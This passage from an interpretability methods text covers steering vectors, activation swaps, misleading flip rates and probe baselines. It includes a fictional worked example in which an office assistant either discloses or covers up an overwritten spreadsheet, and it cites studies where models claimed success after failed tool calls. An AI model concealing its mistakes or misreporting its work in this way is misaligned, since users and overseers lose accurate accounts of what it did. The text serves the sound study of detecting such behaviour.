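Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers, because otherwise later layers could add it back. The model then responded to 9 of 50 requests with a question, down from 21. When the two halves of the data were swapped, the count fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of most replies. The vectors computed from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so they pointed in largely the same direction.

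This is good evidence that Llama uses the direction when it asks for clarification. But removing a direction can also change behavior by pushing the model toward a default. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that deleting a language direction at layer 24 of a small Qwen model cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176. The paper describes this as a fallback to English and does not conclude that the direction is strictly necessary for language identity.

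Setting the component h·v̂ to zero may be a large disturbance. If the component normally lies between 7 and 9, zero is far outside that range. Replacing the component with its average, 8, removes only its variation between prompts or samples.

A failed removal is also ambiguous. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, found a direction that predicted false statements with about 80% accuracy, but deleting the direction did not prevent the false statements, and the signal reappeared in later layers. Steering can also fail when a single direction doesn't capture how the model represents a concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a small neural network could detect several factual concepts in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B that a linear readout could not. It also reports that differences of means fail as steering vectors in such cases.

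Jalal-Kamali's results do little to explain why two samples of one request diverge. The vector comes from the last prompt token, so it reflects differences between requests. The outcome also hardly varied between samples. When Jalal-Kamali reran 50 of the requests without steering, always picking the most probable token, 48 replies got the same label as the original sampled replies.

### Swapping activations between branches

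In the borderline request example, the refusal rate is 0.95 after "Sorry" and 0.03 after "Here". To find out how the first word changes the odds of refusal, a researcher can run the model on the reply that begins with "Here" and insert activations from the one that begins with "Sorry". Merrill and Srivastava used this design when they swapped attention head activations at deceptive forks.

Swapping every layer's activation at the first word would be the same as typing "Sorry" in place of "Here", so the refusal rate would become 0.95. A useful swap therefore replaces less, for example one layer or only the component along v:

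h′ = h + (h_donor·v̂ − h·v̂)v̂

Here h_donor is the activation from the "Sorry" branch. The result can be expressed as the fraction of the gap that the swap closes:

R = (p_swapped − p_Here) / (p_Sorry − p_Here)

If the swap raises the refusal rate from 0.03 to 0.49, then R is 0.46/0.92, or 0.5. *Test, then Route* (2026) uses the same fraction for swaps between prompts, but with differences between answer scores instead of probabilities. It also counts an answer as flipped only if the two permitted answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30, which excludes swaps that merely break the model.

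Unlike adding v at a chosen strength, this swap changes the component along v only by the amount it differs between two real branches. The swap can still mislead, because it can activate a pathway that was idle in both runs, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the branches, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it is zero in both branches. Let the donor be (1, 0) and the recipient (−1, 0), and swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The recipient becomes (0, 1). Its second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither branch, so the behavior may change.

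Swapping the whole activation would have turned (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which would not have changed the behavior. If swapping one component changes the behavior but swapping the whole activation at the same place does not, the result is suspect. The risk of a misleading result is greatest for directions that a researcher found by searching for a large effect. A difference of means cancels any coordinate that has the same average in both groups, though with few samples some difference may remain by chance. Makelov and colleagues also argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to this problem than swaps inside a layer's feed-forward block.

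A successful swap at "Sorry" would show that v carries the word's influence on the rest of the reply. It would not explain why the software drew "Sorry", because both branches had the same activations before that draw. Evidence of an earlier decision would have to come from a fork whose words do not reveal the outcome, such as the two ways of opening the reasoning about identity theft. If swapping the component along v at that fork changes how often the model later refuses, then v carries a shift toward refusal before the text states a verdict.

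### Why flip rates mislead

Many intervention studies report a flip rate, the share of outputs whose label changes under the intervention. When outputs are sampled randomly, some labels change without any intervention. Suppose a researcher chooses a prompt because one sample was a refusal, and the model refuses that prompt with probability p. A rerun without steering will be an answer with probability 1 − p. If p = 0.7, a steering vector with no effect will have a flip rate of 30% on average.

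| Refusal rate without steering | Refusal rate with steering | Refusals that "flip" | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 30% | None |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 65% | 35 points |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 36% | 35 points |

Flip rates of 30% and 36% can therefore mean no effect in one case and a large effect in the other. If a researcher samples many prompts once and keeps those that gave a refusal, the expected flip rate without steering is E[p(1 − p)]/E[p], where p is a prompt's probability of refusal. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts, that is (1/6)/(1/2), or one third.

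Akarlar's main experiment, which used a same-prompt split, shows how much this baseline matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 61 prompts 20 times each, and 27 of them produced at least two correct and two false completions. On eight of these 27 prompts, Akarlar swapped activations between correct and false runs just after the first generated token, with three trials per prompt at each of 28 layers. At the best layer for each direction, inserting a correct activation turned 33.3% of false runs into correct ones, and inserting a false activation turned 87.5% of correct runs into false ones. Akarlar concludes that a model easily shifts into a false statement but has difficulty shifting out of it.

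Reruns without a swap were correct 10.4% of the time, which is an appropriate baseline for the 33.3%, but Akarlar reports no such baseline for the 87.5%. The other 89.6% of reruns were either false or too unclear to classify. The false rate could therefore have been 87.5% without a swap, in which case the swap had no effect. In the published counts for all 27 mixed prompts, 55% of ordinary completions were false and 32% were correct, so the prompts used for the swaps apparently produced false statements more often.

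The correction rate is weak evidence too. It averaged 16.0% over the 28 layers, and the best layer reached 33.3%, or 8 of 24 trials. If every layer had a true rate of 16% and the trials were independent, at least one layer would reach 8 of 24 about 55% of the time. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory. A fairer baseline for both directions would keep the first generated token and resample the rest without a swap, since that token may already have changed the odds of each outcome.

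Always picking the most probable token removes the random flips but distorts the size of the effect. If steering raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.40 to 0.51, the reply chosen this way to the borderline request changes from an answer to a refusal, while the refusal rate in ordinary samples rises by only 10 points. If steering raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, the reply doesn't change, although the refusal rate in ordinary samples rises by 32 points.

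### A better design

The quantity to measure is the change in the outcome probability:

1. Choose the vector, layer and range of strengths on one set of prompts, then leave them alone.
2. On new prompts, draw about 30 samples each with and without the intervention. Draw the unsteered samples afresh, even if earlier ones served to select the prompts.
3. Repeat at several strengths in both directions.
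4. Repeat with random vectors and with vectors for unrelated behaviors, all of equal size.
5. Label garbled or unfinished outputs separately, and test abilities that should stay the same.

With 50 prompts and 30 samples per condition, random sampling alone gives the average change a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points. Differences between prompts add to this error, so confidence intervals should again treat the prompt as the unit of analysis.

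Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted the strength of each vector so that all of them changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They tested a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B.

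None of the 320 random vectors matched the CAA vector's effect, but on average they had 26.5% of it. Comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one would have made the whole effect seem specific to the CAA vector. Vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the CAA vector had 73% of its effect, so beating random vectors doesn't show that a vector is the best or only one for the behavior.

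Luo and colleagues also found a problem with label-shuffled controls, which reverse some of the paired differences at random before averaging:

v_shuffled = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ, with each εᵢ equal to +1 or −1 at random

If the differences dᵢ all point in nearly the same direction, the signed differences mostly cancel, leaving a short vector along that direction or its opposite. Scaling it to full strength restores the original vector or its reverse. In the Qwen3 data, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. The more consistent the differences are, the less a shuffled control differs from the vector it is meant to test. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports an average effect near zero for its shuffled vectors, but such an average can hide large effects in both directions.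 Publishing the cosines with the results would reveal this.

Vectors for unrelated behaviors are a stricter test than random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports one comparison using a vector meant to make a Qwen model carry out a particular task. On a normalized scale, that vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector and 0.612 to 0.665 for three structured comparison vectors. In Llama, the target vector had an effect of 0.824, and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085. With only a random control, the target vector would have looked specific to the task in both models.

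The test prompts should include cases where the behavior should not change. Luo and colleagues replayed vectors in two models on 64 facts, once with a user who got the fact wrong and once with a user who got it right. Under both scoring methods, the vectors raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, they lowered it when the user was right. The vectors apparently made the model contradict the user. If the test had included only mistaken users, this effect would have looked like a gain in truthfulness.

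### OpenAI's latent attribution

Testing vectors one at a time becomes impractical when there are millions of candidates. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use pairs of completions from the same prompts to choose which candidates to test. Their candidates are the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary typically has about 2 million directions, with one direction dᵢ for each latent i.

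Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied two models with unwanted behavior. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of completions from this model, each with one misaligned and one aligned completion, using prompts that produced both kinds. They collected 148 pairs for the other model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

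The method estimates how much each latent contributed to a completion C. Let aₜ be the activation at prompt token t in a middle layer, ā the average activation over many prompts, and L the model's loss on C, which is lower when C is more probable. If replacing the latent's component aₜ·dᵢ with its average ā·dᵢ would raise the loss, the latent was making C more probable. Calculating this for every latent would take millions of runs, so the method uses the slope of the loss, gₜ = ∇L, to approximate the change:

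δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ·dᵢ)((aₜ − ā)·dᵢ)

A latent scores high only if it would make C more probable and is unusually active on this prompt. A latent that could produce the behavior but is at its average value scores zero. The approximation is poor if the slope changes much between the current value and the average.

The method averages δ over the prompt tokens, subtracts the score for the completion without the behavior, C′, and averages over pairs. Since C and C′ follow the same prompt, aₜ is identical for both. Only the slopes differ, so with g′ₜ for the slope of the loss on C′, the difference is

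δᵢ,ₜ(C) − δᵢ,ₜ(C′) = −[(gₜ − g′ₜ)·dᵢ][(aₜ − ā)·dᵢ]

Suppose a latent is 2 units above its average, and the slope of L with respect to the latent is −0.4 for the misaligned completion C and 0.1 for the aligned completion C′. The scores are 0.8 and −0.2, a difference of 1.0. If L is the total loss over a completion, setting the latent to its average would divide the odds of C against C′ by about e¹, or 2.7.

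The score therefore identifies features of the prompt's state that favor one completion over the other, but not why a particular run produced the completion it did. A latent might raise the chance of a misaligned completion from 0.1 to 0.3, but it would do so equally in the misaligned run and the aligned run. Activations over the prompt are identical within each pair, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed a second, aligned model to use a method that compares those activations.

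They then tested the 100 latents with the largest differences by steering. They subtracted each latent in the misaligned model and added it in the separate aligned one, sampled new completions, and had GPT-5 grade them. In both case studies, this set had more latents that changed the behavior than the set of 100 chosen by activation difference, and the average change was larger. The post also plots the typical range of effects for random latents.

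The same latent ranked first in both studies, and adding it produced the largest increases of any latent tested, 53% in misalignment and 40% in undesirable validation. The words most associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activate it most are heated political arguments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

The steering check is good evidence that the method finds latents that can change behavior. The increases of 53% and 40% came from adding the feature to a model that didn't normally misbehave, so they don't measure how much the misaligned models rely on it. The increase in misalignment may also be partly due to tone, since steering produced violent and extreme rhetoric, which a grader is likely to count as misaligned whatever its content.

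### When steering vectors are reliable

Average effects can hide large differences between inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets. In several, steering moved almost half the inputs in the wrong direction. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "Yes" or had a particular letter, although the training data balanced these options.

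Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict such failures on 36 of these behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. About a third of inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Two properties of the training activations predicted success:

- Agreement is the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. When the differences point the same way, one vector can stand in for all of them.
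- Separation is the distance between the two groups along the steering vector, in units of their spread: d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2), where m and s are each group's mean and standard deviation along the vector.

If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. Datasets with higher agreement or separation had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that steering moved the wrong way.

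More data or better prompts did not fix the unreliable cases. About 150 pairs were enough to settle the vector's direction for most datasets. Braun also tried seven ways of prompting the model for the training activations. The resulting vectors differed, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they worked about equally well on average and tended to fail on the same datasets. Braun suspects that the model does not represent the behaviors in those datasets along a single direction.

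A researcher can compute both measures for a same-prompt split, using the difference between the two outcomes' averages within each prompt. Agreement needs a correction for chance because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. For example, each of 100 random directions has a cosine of about 0.1 with their average. When a prompt has few samples of one outcome, noise lowers agreement, so a low value may mean only that the differences are poorly measured.

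Prompts on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect are harder to identify from sampled text than from the answer scores that Tan and Braun used. With 30 samples per condition and a propensity near 0.5, the standard error of the measured change on one prompt is 13 percentage points. Even if steering raised the true refusal rate by 10 points on every prompt, the measured rate would fall on about a fifth of them.

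Steering can also damage unrelated abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* set a limit on how far scores could fall on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, chose the strongest setting within that limit, and checked it on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit. With limits of 3 and 5 points, 40 of 55 and 43 of 56 did.

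Other abilities declined even within the 3-point limit. Accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. In free text, subtracting the refusal vector lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale of 0 to 4, but adding it also lowered the score, to 2.51. Some steered Llama 3.1 replies never ended.

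## Deciding which explanation fits: a worked example

This example is fictional, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. An office assistant built on a language model has updated a sales spreadsheet and overwritten the March figures by mistake. The user asks for a report on the work. The assistant reasons for several sentences and then writes the report, in which one sentence either discloses the mistake (outcome 1) or covers it up.

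A researcher has three prompts of this kind, A, B and C, with different spreadsheets and differently worded requests. Each gives 120 disclosures in 300 samples, a propensity of 0.4, so the researcher can't tell them apart by their counts alone.

Real assistants also misreport failures. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models, given ordinary instructions and shown a failed tool call, claimed success in 22.8% of responses. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found dishonest reports in 14.1% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0.7. The rate was 45.3% when the tool signaled success but returned a redacted value. The 45.3% figure comes from one response to each of 86 items, so it doesn't show whether the outcome varies when the same item is sampled repeatedly.

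### Finding the forks

The researcher cuts the samples after the first word and after every sentence, and generates new continuations from each cut. The outcome probability changes at a different place in each prompt:

| Prompt | Text at the fork | Samples | Disclosures | Outcome probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First word is "Unfortunately" | 120 | 114 | 0.95 |
| A | First word is "Great" | 180 | 6 | 0.033 |
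| B | "The board will see these numbers" | 120 | 108 | 0.90 |
| B | "The user wants a short report" | 180 | 12 | 0.067 |
| C | None before the report states the outcome | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |

In B, the two sentences come in the middle of the reasoning, before the assistant mentions disclosing anything. In C, the probability stays at 0.4 until the sentence that discloses or conceals the mistake.

The variance of the outcome is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for every prompt, and the expected squared change at each fork gives its share. For A, the first word contributes

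0.4 × (0.95 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.033 − 0.4)² = 0.121 + 0.081 = 0.202

which is 84% of 0.24. For B, the sentence in the reasoning contributes

0.4 × (0.9 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.067 − 0.4)² = 0.100 + 0.067 = 0.167

or 69%. The remaining 16% in A and 31% in B arise when the report states the outcome. In C, that sentence accounts for all of the variance.

A flat curve like C's needs a check, because estimates from a limited number of continuations vary. Suppose the researcher generates 100 continuations from just before the decisive sentence in each of 30 samples. If the true probability is 0.4 every time, sampling error alone will give the 30 estimates a standard deviation of about √(0.24/100), or 0.05. In A and B, where the earlier text has already separated the samples, the standard deviations would be about 0.45 and 0.41, so 30 samples are plenty to distinguish either case from C.

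### What each test would show

The numbers in the next table are AUROCs within each prompt, and they assume that every probe does as well as possible.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe before generation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probe just before the fork | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probe just before the report states the outcome | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the average over the whole response | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
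| Text-only classifier, up to where the report states the outcome | 0.96, from the first word alone | Up to 0.92 | 0.50 |

The probe before generation can only give all 300 samples of a prompt the same disclosure probability, 0.4.

A probe just before the fork does no better, even in B, because nothing earlier in the text has changed the odds. In A, the state just before the fork is the pre-generation state. In C, the fork is the sentence that states the outcome. If a real probe scored above 0.5 just before a supposed fork, the odds would have started to shift earlier, and the researcher should resample from earlier cuts.

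The prompts differ in what a probe can read between the fork and the statement of the outcome. A has 120 × 180 = 21,600 pairs of a disclosing and a concealing sample. In 114 × 174 = 19,836 of them, the disclosing sample begins with "Unfortunately" and the concealing one with "Great". Another 1,728 pairs have the same first word, and each counts as half. The first word alone therefore gives an AUROC of 20,700/21,600, or 0.96. The same calculation for B gives 0.92. In C, a probe has nothing to read before the text states the outcome.

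The difference of means over whole responses includes the sentence about the mistake, so it is large for all three prompts and doesn't distinguish between them.

A text-only classifier easily identifies A because it reaches the ceiling of 0.96 by reading one word, so activations can't improve the prediction. In B, a language model trained on the same text might also reach the ceiling, but a word counter trained on other prompts probably would not, because the sentence about the board is specific to this task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a real result of this kind in its November 2026 version. It pairs a correct with an incorrect solution to the same logic question and cuts both after 48 tokens, before either has stated an answer. In 74% of pairs, a probe gave the correct solution the higher score, and a language model fine-tuned to judge the same openings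 from their text did about as well.

The classifier is informative only if the cut comes before the outcome. The same study had earlier cut each solution at its final-answer line, but an audit found that 871 of 1,557 solutions (56%) had stated the correct conclusion before that line.

Interventions at the fork would give different results for the three prompts. In A, the researcher doesn't need to change the activations. Replacing "Great" with "Unfortunately" and resampling raises the disclosure rate from 0.033 to 0.95.

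In B, the researcher can first reword the sentence. If "The directors are going to look at this file" also gives a disclosure rate near 0.9, the effect depends on the sentence's meaning and not its exact words. The researcher can then compute a vector from forks in other prompts. In samples with the sentence about a short report, the researcher replaces the component along this vector with its value from samples with the sentence about the board. If this swap raises the disclosure rate from 0.067 to 0.65, it closes (0.65 − 0.067)/(0.9 − 0.067), or 70%, of the gap between the branches. If swaps along random directions have no effect, this result is good evidence that the vector carries much of the sentence's influence.

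In C, swapping activations between disclosing and concealing samples just before the decisive sentence should leave the disclosure rate at 0.4, the same as in fresh reruns without a swap.

### The verdicts

A is a case of token commitment, in which the assistant draws its first word at random and then writes a response consistent with it. Here the first word is "Unfortunately", so the rest of the response gives bad news.

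In B, the outcome becomes likely during the reasoning, before any words about disclosure, and the shift can be read from the activations. This fits the definition of an upstream decision. A random draw started the shift, as in A, but in B the sentence doesn't announce the outcome and still has its effect when reworded. Real data will include cases in between, such as a first word that only hints at trouble.

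This conclusion requires more than evidence that an answer is readable early. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B work through small arithmetic problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, over several lines ending in a yes-or-no verdict. At each token, they computed how much more probable "yes" was than "no" as the final verdict. On average, this preference settled on the eventual answer 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. But the model always picked the most probable token, so each prompt had only one answer and there was no difference between samples to explain. Steering moved the preference but did not reliably change the answer the model wrote.

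In C, the outcome is random and isn't settled until the end, when the model samples the decisive sentence. Given the prompt, the probability of concealment is 0.6.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a real case that resembles C before an option is randomly drawn and A afterward. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, received a list of ten options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". All runs were then in the same state, so no run could contain its own choice. When asked later, the models gave answers spread over the ten options. Once a randomly drawn choice was in the text, their later preference matched it in about 99% of branches.

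Shkolnikov also shows why one concealing sample from C would be weak evidence of what the model favored. The two models read a factual record and answered a yes-or-no question about it. They sometimes gave false answers even when they assigned the true answer a higher probability. When the sampling settings left a false answer possible, about one response in five was false.

### What pooling hides

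Suppose the researcher combines the 900 samples and reads the activations just before the report states the outcome. The best possible scores are the outcome probabilities: 0.95 and 0.033 for the samples of A, 0.9 and 0.067 for B, and 0.4 for C. Their pooled AUROC is 0.89. The researcher could conclude from this that the model usually determines the outcome before reporting it, which is false for C.

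The pooled difference of means is just as misleading. In A, 95% of disclosing samples and 3.3% of concealing ones begin with "Unfortunately", so the difference at this position is 0.917 times the gap between the two branches. In B the factor is 0.833, and in C the difference is zero apart from noise. Averaging the three gives

v = 0.31 d_A + 0.28 d_B

where d_A and d_B are the gaps between the branches of A and B. A researcher might call v the disclosure direction, although it is a mixture of the effects of an opening word and a remark about the board.

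Pooling also changes the shape of the curve. The gap between the average outcome probability in disclosing samples and in concealing ones equals the share of the variance settled so far:

| Point in the response | A | B | C | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first word | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| After the fork in B's reasoning | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.51 |
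| After the report states the outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No prompt in the example has a curve like that of the pooled gap, which grows from 0 to 0.28, 0.51 and 1 as if a decision were forming gradually.

All of this happens even though the three prompts have equal propensities. When propensities differ, pooling adds a further problem, because a probe can score well by recognizing the prompt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* splits the pooled AUROC into two parts:

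AUROC_pooled = (N_same A_same + N_diff A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

N_same is the number of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and A_same is the share of those pairs that the score orders correctly. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. On average, 99.05% of pairs in the data came from different questions. One confidence measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question.

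Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published type of probe that predicts from the first four tokens of reasoning whether a solution will be correct, and found a larger discrepancy. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems and 0.496 within problems. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on the problem's difficulty reached 0.873. Bulut points out that with one sample per problem, no two solutions come from the same problem, so even a high AUROC can't show that a probe distinguishes between attempts at the same problem.

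*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) partly fixes this by subtracting each problem's average activation and averaging the AUROCs computed within problems. In the spreadsheet example, that average would be (0.96 + 0.92 + 0.50)/3, or 0.79, which still doesn't match the AUROC of any of the prompts. Distinguishing A, B and C requires a separate curve for each.

### Limiting the claim to what the design supports

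Even a good result for B leaves open what went on inside the model. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims about a model that chooses between options:

- Content: the activations contain information about what would follow from an option.
- Computation: the model actively works out those consequences.
- Causal guidance: the information influences the choice.

Each of these needs its own evidence. In B, the probe after the fork supports a claim about content, and the successful swap supports a claim about guidance. Neither shows that the assistant compared the consequences of disclosing and concealing. "Decision" in the verdict on B therefore means only that the odds of disclosing shifted before the words appeared.

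Sion's own experiments examined whether a model's activations contain information about the option it rejects. The prompt described a small network of states, in which actions A and B led along separate branches to different rewards, and Gemma 4 31B chose an action. Sion then tested whether a probe could use the activation at the last prompt token to identify the second state along the rejected branch from six candidates. Sion had already discarded one version of the task because, in all 300 pilot cases, the state to be identified had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program could therefore find it without following any path.

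The test used pairs of related networks, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right on both. Independent guessing would succeed on 1/36 of pairs, or 2.8%. Sion fixed the probe and the criterion in advance and ran the test once, on 293 pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of them. A classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%. The criterion required the probe to beat four baselines, but the probe clearly beat only one.

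This failure did not show that the information was absent. Follow-up work found that the probe could not even identify state names that appeared in the prompt, because it represented each name by a fixed vector that ignored context. When Sion replaced these vectors with the model's activations at the names, success on pairs rose to 0.688.

The improved probe had a different flaw. Only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each branch, so identifying the state on the chosen branch also reveals the rejected state by elimination. A control that used this elimination succeeded on 81.8% of pairs, more than the probe that looked for the rejected state directly. The probe's success was therefore not evidence of information specific to the rejected branch.

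Splitting samples of one prompt into two outcomes has the same weakness. Suppose a probe appears to detect that concealment was the rejected alternative in samples where the assistant discloses the mistake. Concealment is the rejected alternative in all of those samples, so the probe may only be detecting disclosure.

Sion fixed the design by giving the rejected branch two possible continuations, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end. Two matched networks swapped these roles but kept the chosen action the same. Because of the order of the text, the model's activations at both candidate names were bit-for-bit identical in the two networks. A decoder that uses only the choice and those activations must therefore give the same answer for both networks, so it is right exactly half the time.

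The original rule for judging success was also wrong, because it assumed that a probe without information would get both networks in a pair right 25% of the time. A probe that always gives the two networks opposite labels, but assigns them at random, gets both right half the time. In simulations with such a probe, the rule produced a false positive every time. Sion therefore switched to accuracy on single networks, where chance is 50%, and tested it by randomly reversing the signs of the average results for families of related networks.

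A first attempt was inconclusive because the probe failed a positive control, a test on information known to be available. With more data and another layer, the probe picked the correct state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, above the required 80%. Its accuracy was 0.756 for the chosen branch's continuation and 0.521 (p = 0.18) for the rejected branch's. In a version where the activations at the names could differ between the networks, accuracy was 0.703, but Sion could not attribute this to the state before the choice alone.

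Sion concludes that this probe did not detect the rejected continuation under these conditions, and takes no position on whether the model represents rejected futures. The repaired experiment was exploratory. Sion did not run a confirmatory test, because with about 600 families it would have had only a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

The spreadsheet example also needs a positive control. Without one, the researcher could not tell whether an AUROC of 0.5 in C means that there is nothing to detect or that the probe is insensitive. An AUROC of 0.92 from the same kind of probe in B, where resampling shows that there is something to detect, would make the second explanation less likely.

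### What a study should report

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers in this field and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), for example, one direction predicted behavior within questions better than chance (a score of 0.632), but removing it changed nothing. In another model, removing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced the behavior by 4.8 percentage points.

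*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks researchers to state the uncertainty of each result, the chance baselines they tested against, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds stability across random seeds and data splits. For a same-prompt split, these recommendations come down to the following:

| What to report | Claim it permits |
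|---|---|
| Outcome counts for each prompt, with the sampling settings | How often the behavior occurs, and on which prompts it is mixed |
| AUROC within prompts, on new prompts, with a shuffled-label baseline | The probe separates samples and not only prompts |
| Outcome-probability curves for individual prompts, with the number of continuations | Where in the text the outcome became likely |
| Probe and text-only results from before the first words that reveal the outcome | The outcome is predictable before the text states it, and how much the probe adds to that text model |
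| A positive control for any null result | This probe would probably have found a signal of similar strength |
| Change in outcome probability under steering, against fresh reruns and comparison vectors | The direction can change the behavior |
| Swaps between branches at a fork that doesn't reveal the outcome | The direction carries part of the fork's influence on the outcome |
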